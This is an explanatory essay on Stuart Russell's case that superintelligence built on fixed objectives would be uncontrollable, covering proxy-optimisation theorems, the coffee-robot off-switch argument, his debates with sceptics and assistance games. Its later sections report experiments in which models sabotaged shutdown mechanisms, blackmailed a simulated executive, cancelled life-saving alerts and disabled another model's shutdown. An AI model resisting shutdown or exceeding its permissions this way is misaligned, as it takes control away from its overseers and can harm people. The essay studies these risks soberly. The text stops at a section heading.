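# Stuart Russell on the risk of superintelligence: his argument, his research centre and his call for a prohibition

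## Stuart Russell and the terms of his argument

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the most prominent researchers to warn that people could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI). He believes that superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds human ability in essentially every cognitive task, is possible. He also believes it would be uncontrollable if engineers built it in the usual way, by giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it find the means. An alternative is to build machines designed to be uncertain about what people want and to keep learning it, but this approach exists only in outline and is not yet a working technology. Russell therefore concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until its builders can show that it is safe.

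### How Russell came to the problem

Russell and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field. It teaches the methods Russell now criticises, treating AI as the design of agents that act rationally in pursuit of their objectives. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use the book, according to the Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*, a Cambridge University biography. Some of his unease was already present in the 1994 edition, whose last chapter was titled "What if we succeed?", as Chace recalled in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*.

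His research at the time was on other subjects, but two parts of it turned out to matter. The first, according to Quanta Magazine, was his conclusion that neither people nor computers can be perfectly rational, because nobody can calculate which action now will lead to the best outcome trillions of actions later. People instead set vague long-term goals and work towards them through nearer ones. The second was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes behaviour and infers its purpose. Russell introduced it in 1998 and later refined it with Andrew Ng. For example, if someone walks past two cafés every morning to reach a third, an observer can infer that they probably prefer the third.

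Russell turned to AI risk around 2013 and 2014. In 2014, while on sabbatical in Paris, he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the metro to learn his tenor part for a choir when it struck him that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". This raised the question of how a machine could know what that was. A few months later, while talking with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher of AI risk, at a meeting at the German foreign ministry, Russell realised that his own 1998 work offered a start, because a machine unsure of what people prefer could learn it from what they do. In a later conversation, which appears in Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty*, he added that the permanence of the machine's uncertainty was a key part of the idea. This account is Russell's own recollection, years afterwards, and it is unusually tidy, but the 1998 work is on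 the record, so he at least had a basis for the idea by then.

In the same year he warned the public of the danger in "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines", a Huffington Post article written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and prompted by the film *Transcendence*. The Independent published the text in Britain as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The four argued that no physical law stops particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and that machines with superhuman intelligence could go on to improve their own design. They wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared the general attitude to that of people who learn that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades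 and reply that they will leave the lights on.

The physics in that article shows that superintelligence is possible, but leaves open when it might come and whether it would do harm. The four named a handful of non-profit institutes working on the problem and urged readers to think about what they could do, but did not propose a remedy. Russell spent the next years working on one. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and in 2019 set out his case for general readers in *Human Compatible*, a book based on three principles for machines that defer to people.

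In 2021 Russell became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). He used them to argue that the current approach to AI is wrong. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, elected him a Fellow in 2025; the University of Oxford's *Eight Oxford Scientists Elected Fellows of the Royal Society* (2025) lists him as an honorary fellow of Wadham College. He has also campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

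### Agents, objectives and utility

Most of Russell's vocabulary is older than AI. In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) traces it from Aristotle through eighteenth-century mathematics to modern economics. The basic term is *agent*, which means anything that perceives and acts. A thermostat is an agent because it senses a room's temperature and switches the boiler on or off. Unlike an estate agent, an agent in this sense need not act on anyone else's behalf.

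An *objective* is what an agent's actions are supposed to bring about. A satnav whose objective is to reach the airport in the least time will send a driver down a lane full of potholes to save forty seconds, because its objective doesn't include avoiding potholes.

*Utility* is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for someone. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli used the idea to separate the value of a thing from its price. Twenty pounds has much less utility for a rich man than for someone stranded without the fare home. Utilities represent a person's *preferences*. Russell uses this word very broadly, to mean a ranking of possible futures that reflects everything the person cares about.

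Outcomes are seldom certain, so an agent needs a way to compare gambles. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an action *a*, it is the sum over all outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is its utility. For example, a commuter puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent. A dry walk with free hands is worth 10 to her, a soaking is worth 0, and a walk with an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so she should take the umbrella. If the chance of rain falls to 10 per cent, the expected utility of leaving it at home rises to 9, and she should leave it.

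In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The theorem is a large part of why researchers came to treat "intelligent" and "good at maximising expected utility" as nearly the same thing. It does not require the utilities themselves to be correct. Suppose the commuter hates carrying umbrellas and the true figure is 3, not 8. An adviser working from the wrong number will do the arithmetic correctly and still tell her to take one. A cleverer adviser with a better weather forecast will make the same mistake with more confidence, and Russell builds his whole diagnosis on this point.

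### Learning from reward, and alignment

In *reinforcement learning* an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a number called a reward and comes to repeat whatever raised it, much as a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting sits more often. The designer writes the reward function, which determines how much reward the agent receives, and the system learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The policy should maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a biscuit two steps away counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of a biscuit now. Shortly before Russell's Paris sabbatical, a neural network trained this way had learned from scratch to play Atari video games well, with the score as its reward.

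Satnavs and game-playing networks work very differently, but each has an objective that people supplied and that the system takes as given. Russell calls this the *standard model*. He points out that other fields use it too. Control engineers minimise a cost, statisticians minimise a loss and economists maximise welfare, all assuming that somebody has written down the right quantity.

*Alignment* means that an AI system pursues what the people it affects want. The word also refers to the work of achieving this. A builder who skips the damp-proofing because he was told to finish by Friday has followed the instruction but is badly out of alignment with the client.

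Russell has become uneasy with the term. He gave an interview in October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quotes his reaction: "I think it's about time." He also said that he had first used the term in 2014 and now regretted it, according to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). People take it to mean machines that match us perfectly and know exactly what we want, and he thinks that goal is out of reach.

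Russell has retreated less than the headline suggests. His proposal depends on the machine always being uncertain about exactly what people want. He also doesn't propose to give it one approved morality. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he told a critic that he knew of nobody in alignment research who believed there was a single universal set of human values to put into the machine.

### AGI, superintelligence and the end of 2026

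*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of intellectual tasks. It would be like a new colleague who could go from the accounts to a contract dispute to planning an office move, and soon do each job as well as a good specialist. In McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, Russell calls the label "a little bit of a marketing term", and he often writes "general-purpose AI" instead.

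*Superintelligence* is a stronger term. The preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence, the 2025 call for a prohibition that Russell signed, uses it for systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A superintelligence would outmatch everyone in the way a phone's chess program outmatches a player who loses every game to it, but in science, negotiation and military planning as well as in chess.

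Russell warns against imagining that machine intelligence rises along a single scale and passes human intelligence on a particular day. When he wrote in 2022, search engines had superb memories but could not plan, and the reverse was true of chess programs. He argued that by the time a system is general, it will already be far ahead of people in many respects. The line between AGI and superintelligence is therefore hard to draw in practice, which complicates any attempt to write it into law.

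AI is now strong enough to make the question pressing. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. In the same month METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research.

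Russell did not expect progress to come by this route. In 2022 he thought it over-optimistic to expect more data and computing power to be enough, and he predicted a swing away from pure deep learning towards systems built on logic and probability. Two years later, in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) still thought that large language models, the technology behind Claude, might be a detour on the way to AGI, though he mentioned that his co-author Norvig believed the basic template was already there. Norvig's view has held up better. Russell's misjudgement does little to weaken his argument about the danger, which concerns what a very capable machine would do, whatever technique makes it capable. It is a bigger problem for his remedy, which needed time.

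### How the parts depend on one another

In his opening statement to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Russell described the problem of control as how people could keep power, forever, over entities that would become more powerful than themselves (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *AI Regulation*, 2023). He thinks they cannot do so under the standard model, because people are unable to state their objectives completely and correctly, and a sufficiently capable machine will pursue the faulty objectives even if people resist.

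Russell locates the danger in a machine's certainty about an objective that is wrong, so his remedy is to remove the certainty. A machine that knows it may be mistaken about what people want has a reason to ask them, to leave alone what it does not understand, and to let people switch it off. Russell thinks mathematicians can prove such properties "under certain assumptions". Someone who rejects this account of the danger, perhaps because they think a really intelligent machine would understand what its makers meant, has little reason to want the new design.

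Russell acknowledges that the design is not ready. In the 2024 talk, he told safety researchers that they could not yet ask people to throw away ChatGPT and buy one of these systems instead. His team had an assistant that could work out what a player was building in Minecraft and help. Researchers still had to account for people's irrationality, their changing preferences, and the presence of many people and many machines at once. He hoped that several such machines would not interfere with one another, but nobody had proved it.

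His demand for rules and a prohibition comes from this gap and from his view of how much money is at stake. In the 2022 essay he imagined general-purpose AI raising everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living by rich-country measures. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a permanent gain of $674 trillion a year is worth about $13,500 trillion today (674 ÷ 0.05). The estimate is crude and leaves out who would get the money, but it explains why he doubts that companies will wait for the safe design of their own accord. He then called the momentum apparently unstoppable, and hoped for something less drastic than the bans on thinking machines in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*. Three years later he signed a call for a conditional ban on superintelligence.

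A critic who shows that Russell's design would fail has, if anything, strengthened his case for a prohibition, because the dangerous method would then have no replacement in sight. To refute the whole position, a critic has to attack the diagnosis, and even then some of the rules might be justified on other grounds, such as the risk that terrorists misuse AI.

The prohibition also depends on someone eventually being able to meet its condition. Russell wants developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within set limits, and he blames the industry for choosing a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements. If no technology allows such statements about superintelligence, a ban "until it is safe" never ends. Russell has considered two fallbacks for that case. One is a machine that can only choose the next valid step in a mathematical proof, which he expects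 would be fairly easy to prove safe and still worth a great deal of money. The other is to have no computers at all, as in the world of *Dune*.

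## Why fixed objectives become dangerous in capable machines

Russell has argued against the standard model since 2014, in essays, lectures, testimony and a good deal of sparring online. His wording varies, but the argument comes down to four premises:

1. People cannot state in advance, completely and correctly, everything they care about.
2. A machine that optimises strongly for an incomplete objective will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out.
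3. Almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stay switched on and to gain resources.
4. When a machine and people pursue incompatible things, the more capable side gets its way.

If all four are true, an objective that does little harm in a weak machine could be disastrous in a strong one. The strong machine would do more damage to the things people forgot to include in the objective, and they could no longer stop it.

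Russell's best-known illustrations support different premises of his argument. The story of King Midas supports premises 1 and 2. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. The coffee-fetching robot supports premise 3, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The gorilla problem supports premise 4. According to expanding.mind's summary of *Human Compatible*, the problem is that people who create a superior intelligence lose control of their own future. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide. The comparison gives no reason to expect conflict between people and machines, so that reason has to come from the other premises.

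### Leaving things out

In an interview for the *AI Podcast*, Russell traced the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who saw Arthur Samuel's draughts program learn to play better than Samuel did. Wiener concluded that people had to be certain that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired. Russell thinks that somebody could in theory write down the full range of human concerns, but that this is extremely unlikely in practice.

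For decades the difficulty was hard to see because robots stayed in laboratories. Russell explained in the October 2026 interview reported by InternetUA that a robot that can only drive around a laboratory can safely take orders to go to the lift or greet a visitor, because its owner can foresee most of what it might do. Setting the right objective is harder for a car in traffic. According to Quanta Magazine (2020), very safe self-driving cars go too slowly and brake so often that they make their passengers sick, and the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh has been stuck behind one that had stopped for something like a plastic bag.

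Engineers can add comfort to the list, then progress through traffic, then plastic bags. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, thinks this is just what engineers do. In a debate with Russell, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he pointed out that nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, and that cars also have brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. He thought the scare stories were self-refuting because they all involved an "intelligent" machine with one idiotic goal.

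Russell replied that the number of goals is irrelevant. However many goals a machine has, together they produce a single ranking of possible futures, and that ranking can still be wrong. For example, nobody lists the colour of the sky among human values, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

A designer who assigns weights to speed, safety and comfort combines them into a single score, and anything without a weight counts for nothing. Whether the omitted things come to harm depends on what the machine does to them.

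### What happens to the things left out

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The usual reason is competition for resources, since anything the machine uses for something its objective leaves out could have been used for something the objective includes.

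Suppose someone has 10 units of effort to divide between two goods, *x* and *y*. Their true utility is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. They tell a machine to raise *x* and do not mention *y*.

| Split (*x*, *y*) | Machine's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | 4.47 |
| (6, 4) | 6 | 4.45 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 4.24 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |

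The machine's score doubles while true utility falls by 29 per cent. Most of the loss comes from moving the last unit, which lowers utility by 0.84, compared with about 0.02 for the first. A machine too weak to get past (6, 4) would do almost no harm, and its owner might reasonably conclude that the objective was fine.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a paper from Russell's centre in Berkeley, proves a general result of this kind. In its model, the world has *L* attributes that a person cares about, and a state *s* lists the value of each one. The person's utility *U*(*s*) and a cost function *C*(*s*) are both continuous and rise with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a proxy, a stand-in utility function that depends on only *J* of the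 attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*, and is continuous and rises with each of them. The robot changes the world little by little until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. That would improve the robot's score, so the state would not be final.

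An attribute at its floor need not be a disaster, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which it is. For every utility level *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* must be compact. Loosely, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. They proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the following result. For any utility level, however dreadful, any incomplete proxy and any attribute missing from it, if that attribute's floor is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to that level or below, even with a better optimisation algorithm. (If the process never settles, utility may rise again, but it keeps coming back down.)

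They apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the designers measure only revenue and engagement, and the system puts everything into those two, each reaches about 7.1 and the total is 14.1. In the simulation, which began with plenty of diversity and well-being, true utility rose at first and then fell, whichever two attributes the system was given to maximize.

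In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the general worry but thinks the main theorem states it poorly. He objects that the theorem shows only that optimisation would be ruinous if the floors were low enough, and they might not be. In one of his examples, a person values happiness and beauty equally and starts with 2 of each. A machine that maximises happiness alone drives beauty to zero but raises happiness to about 4.25, which leaves the person slightly better off. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a bad proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

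Neth proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy omits is above its floor today, and any feasible world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the present one. Under this condition, fully optimising the proxy must leave people worse off than they started. The two-goods illustration meets the condition, because the best available utility with no *y* is 3.16. The real world plausibly meets it too, since most people would prefer the present to a world with the most possible wealth and the least possible freedom.

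Premise 2 holds up well after this repair, with the large reservation that both results show where optimisation ends but not how fast it gets there. People might notice the trouble at (8, 2) and intervene. One line of research, surveyed in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), therefore tries to limit how hard a system optimises.

### Did recommender algorithms change their users?

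Russell thinks the world has already seen a large-scale case of premise 2. *Human Compatible* argues from present systems before it turns to superintelligence, as *Book Review* (2020) noted on the blog Slate Star Codex, so it matters whether the present-day example is sound.

Russell's example is the recommender algorithm, which chooses what a social media user sees next. He claimed in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that such algorithms had learned to raise click-through, or how often people click on what they are shown, by manipulating human preferences, with disastrous consequences for democracy. Russell (2023) told the US Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that the algorithms gradually change people's preferences and personalities to make them more predictable consumers of content.

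Suppose a moderate reader clicks on half of the posts she sees, so 100 posts earn 50 clicks. Now suppose the algorithm uses the first 20 posts to push her towards an extreme, and she clicks on only 6 of them. If she then clicks on 80 per cent of the remaining 80 posts, the total is 70. An algorithm that maximises clicks over the whole sequence will therefore change the reader, even though nobody programmed it to and it has no concept of politics.

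Part of Russell's claim is well supported. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then directed AI research at Facebook, confirmed the part about objectives in a 2019 exchange on that site, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He wrote that Facebook had stopped maximising click-through several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell replied that this made his point, because a company that reached billions of people had put in the wrong objective. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, since side effects had appeared and the company had corrected them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also cite research that links engagement metrics to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation.

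None of this shows that the algorithms altered what people wanted. A feed that grows more extreme may be changing its reader's preferences or matching the ones she already had, and her clicks look much the same in both cases. Telling the two apart requires changing the feed and seeing how the reader responds. For three months around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order. People spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly. The experiment can't rule out a slow effect over ten years, or one that happened before it began, but it does suggest that Russell tells the story too confidently. It is safer to conclude that recommenders show how a company can deploy a bad objective at enormous scale, and that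 the claim about changed preferences is plausible but unproven.

Facebook could at least replace its objective once people complained. Russell's third premise is about machines that would stop them.

### The coffee robot and its critics

LeCun had often argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody built one in. The 2019 exchange began when he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article making this argument. They wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do.

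Russell answered with a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A nearby human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred or survival instinct, and that the result is simple mathematics.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If it can disable the switch without losing any reward, its expected reward rises to 1, a gain of 0.05.

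This refutes the claim that a machine will protect itself only if it has a built-in drive to do so. Pinker offered two counterexamples, his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and a bee, which dies when it stings. Neither supports the claim. A phone makes no plans, and the bee dies for the good of the colony, which is the objective that evolution gave it. This fits Russell's argument that a machine will value its survival only as far as survival serves its objective. LeCun made a similar point to Pinker's when he noted that the robot has no reason to stay alive once it has delivered the coffee. That is true if the robot only has to fetch one cup, but a machine whose job is to make money on the stock market always has a reason to stay alive, because that job never ends.

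Zador's better objection was that a robot that attacks people runs a risk, since they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. In the illustration, if tampering with the switch carries more than a 5 per cent chance of losing the coffee anyway, the robot does best to leave the switch alone. Russell complained that Zador was changing the problem, which was fair, but a toy problem can't establish how often real machines will face one like it. How likely resistance is to benefit a machine depends on its capability, because the better it is at escaping notice and avoiding retaliation, the less it risks by tampering. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot need not kill anyone, as it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that he is trying to avoid, among other things, a machine nobody can ever switch off.

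LeCun mainly argued that engineers would have to be astonishingly stupid to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective and a way to add more. He said that societies have always corrected people with education and law, and that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can modify their objectives directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell partly supported this view by showing mathematically that if a person regularly gives a robot a new proxy, built from the attributes that matter most at the time, each step can be a real improvement. Their result assumes that the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and does not hinder the person from changing the proxy. But a robot with a fixed objective has a reason to hinder the person, because a change to its objective would count as a loss under the current one. LeCun's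 method should therefore work well on machines too weak to resist correction, but Russell is worried about machines that are capable of resisting it.

As a last defence, LeCun proposed a second machine built solely to neutralise the rogue one. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, moderated the exchange and took Russell's concern to be that such machines would carry weapons and might have faulty objectives of their own. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk when human existence was at stake. LeCun also remarked that essentially no AI system was autonomous, which was fair in 2019 but is no longer true. Palisade Research, a group that studies the behaviour of AI agents, points out that developers increasingly train models to carry out tasks without human help.

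Pinker trusted testing, and thought it moronic to give any system control of the planet's infrastructure without trying it out first. Russell replied that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a bug in its arithmetic circuitry. Testing a superintelligence would mean simulating the whole world and every way the machine might use it. Russell is surely right that tests cannot guarantee safety, but that does not make disaster likely. In the same conversation, he said he did not think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, followed by a solution or very strong restrictions. In 2020, at least, he was describing a way the technology could fail, which he thought people could avoid by talking about it.

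### Whether machines can be capable enough

Other sceptics dispute premise 4. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. That does not protect chimpanzees from people. The reply answers the claim that the phrase is meaningless, and it shows that a machine need not beat people at everything to win a conflict with them. It leaves open which abilities decide such a conflict. Russell also gave too little weight to Pinker's point that a plan for the real world has to wait for real experiments, however clever the planner.

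Andrew Ng, who had worked with Russell on inverse reinforcement learning, objected that the danger was too far away and compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. The time to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as when the problem arrives. He added that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe. This reply has aged better than his others. In 2020 he told Pinker that he expected superintelligence by the end of the century, a later date than most experts gave. By December 2023, Russell told the Senate, every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought AGI was much closer than previously estimated.

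A third objection is that a really intelligent machine would know better than to pursue a foolish goal. Pinker came close to saying this when he called a machine with a single goal "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell appeals to David Hume, who held that reasoning alone cannot supply one's ultimate aims. Pinker can hardly object to this distinction between reasoning and aims, since he had endorsed it earlier in the same conversation. Bostrom calls the modern version the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell says that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses that are divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that it might understand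 perfectly well and have no reason to care.

### Language models and goals that nobody wrote

The argument so far assumes that somebody writes down an objective and the machine pursues it, but large language models don't work that way. Their developers train them to predict human-written text and usually adjust them with rewards afterwards. Nobody gives the model a goal such as fetching coffee until a user makes that request.

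Russell thinks this makes matters worse. He told the Senate in 2023 that because these systems learn to imitate humans, people should expect them to acquire human-like objectives, and that nobody can determine what those objectives are or when they might become active. In his talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* earlier that year, he asked whether imitation might solve the alignment problem by accident, and said it depends on the type of goal the machine learns. If a machine learns from people to want a wall painted or climate change stopped, everyone benefits, whoever does the work. Russell calls these common goals. Other goals are indexical, meaning they refer to whoever holds them. A machine that learns that Stuart likes coffee should make him a cup but should not want to drink one itself. Wanting to rule the universe and wanting to stay alive are also indexical. Because of this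 distinction, Russell disagrees with people who expect human training data to make AI aligned by default.

In New Delhi in November 2026, Russell said that AI which learns from humans is picking up their survival instinct, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026). AI systems with this instinct would have a reason to act pre-emptively against people if the systems faced a general threat. This argument is separate from the coffee robot example, because a model that had copied the human fear of death would protect itself even without a task to finish, whereas the robot protects itself only to get the coffee.

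Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who spent two summers at Russell's centre, disputes an assumption behind both the Midas story and the theorem, that a machine will pursue the objective its designers give it. He argues that the reward function only adjusts the network during training. It works much like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the network, strengthening some patterns of computation and weakening others. The finished system need not represent the reward at all, let alone pursue it. Similarly, a dog trained with biscuits may develop a habit of sitting at kerbs without planning to break into the biscuit tin.

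Turner's objection seriously weakens the inference from "the designers rewarded the wrong thing" to "the machine will pursue the wrong thing to the limit". It has much less force against a system that searches for plans to satisfy a written objective, as a satnav does. It also does not show that trained systems are safe. If training leaves a network with goals that differ from its reward, designers know even less about what they have built, and Russell said much the same to the Senate about language models. The problem is then unknown objectives rather than badly written ones, and experiments are the obvious way to investigate them.

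The largest body of evidence comes from Palisade. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a simple task in a computer environment that contained a shutdown mechanism. Models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. In some conditions they did so up to 97 per cent of the time. A revised abstract, quoted by a reader at Human Progress, reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Palisade's results refute the claim, made in the article the reader was answering, that language models are as indifferent to being shut down as a chess engine unplugged just before checkmate.

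Why the models resisted is less clear. Their resistance varied with the wording of the prompt, including how strongly it emphasised the instruction to allow shutdown. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a follow-up in which clearer instructions removed the resistance completely. The paper concludes that the models had faced ambiguous instructions and conflicting goals, which made it less likely that they valued survival as an end in itself. It adds that resistance might return in a modified version of the test. The finding counts against a copied survival instinct, but it does not undermine the coffee argument, in which the robot also resists only to finish its task. It also gives some support to LeCun, because better-worded instructions were enough to stop the resistance in these models.

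LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a second experiment in which researchers put a model in charge of a simulated company's e-mail and let it face shutdown. The model blackmailed the human decision-maker 96 per cent of the time, according to Lawfare. When it controlled the company's emergency alerts, it cancelled alerts that it knew would have saved the person's life in 65 per cent of simulations. These figures show what a model can do in a situation designed to tempt it, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen in an ordinary office. Fortune (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind team found scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. It also reported that businesses almost never write prompts that stress this.

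The same article describes tests that point towards imitation. Dawn Song's team at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no language about the importance of goals, yet some models still acted to save other models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model with which it had interacted amicably. The coffee argument does not obviously predict this, because the prompts gave the models no pressing goal that depended on keeping the other models running. According to a later article in Fortune (2026), the models may have been reproducing a pattern from human data, in which people protect those they care about and sometimes strangers. The researchers also considered a general aversion to harming other agents as an explanation, which would be a human trait too, and usually a desirable one.

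## Assistance games, in which the machine must learn what people want

Russell's remedy for faulty objectives is to stop writing the objective into the machine and to give it the job of finding out what people want. He set this out in *Human Compatible* as three principles, which he meant as a guide for researchers and not as laws for a machine to follow:

1. The machine's only aim is to realise human preferences.
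2. The machine is uncertain at first what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Three years before the book came out, Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley had formulated the idea mathematically as a game between a person and a robot. Researchers have since proved results about the remedy, built systems based on it and disputed it, and most of that work concerns this game.

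### What the principles change

The standard model doesn't require a machine's objective to be good for anybody. Russell would instead make human preferences the machine's only aim, which leaves no room for a separate instinct of self-preservation. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he compared this principle with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which tells a robot to protect its own existence. He thinks that law is unnecessary because a robot that is useful to people already has a reason to keep itself in working order. He deals with human autonomy in the same way. If people would rather not become helpless, a well-designed machine will sometimes decline to tie their shoelaces, as parents do with a child who is old enough to learn.

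The machine's uncertainty about what people want is the biggest departure from the standard model. A machine that is sure of its objective has nothing to learn from a person shouting at it to stop. Russell imagines a domestic robot looking after hungry children in a house with an empty fridge. The robot notices the cat and understands its nutritional value but not its sentimental value. If the robot's fixed objective is to feed the children, it cooks the cat. A robot that allowed for preferences it had not yet learned would have a reason to ask first.

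A machine can use behaviour as evidence of what people want without copying it. Russell gives the example of an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. A machine watching him should learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and should look for honest ways to help. Russell thinks a machine could also form a general picture of human preferences from indirect evidence such as novels, which are full of people making choices, and then refine it for each person it meets.

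Russell argues that a machine unsure of what people want can still be useful, because an instruction is evidence of their preferences. Someone who asks for coffee probably prefers coffee to no coffee, other things being equal, so a robot can fetch some without knowing the person's other preferences, as long as it leaves everything else alone. In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) added that leaving things alone is usually safe because people have already arranged the world roughly to suit themselves. A request also gives information about the circumstances. If someone at a desert petrol station asks for coffee and the nearest cup is two hundred miles away, the robot should tell them, because they presumably thought there was coffee nearby.

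This answer covers fewer cases than it seems to. Coffee usually costs money, and Russell admits that a robot cannot tell whether to buy any if it knows nothing about how its owner weighs coffee against money. To be of much use, the machine has to learn how people weigh one thing against another.

### The game

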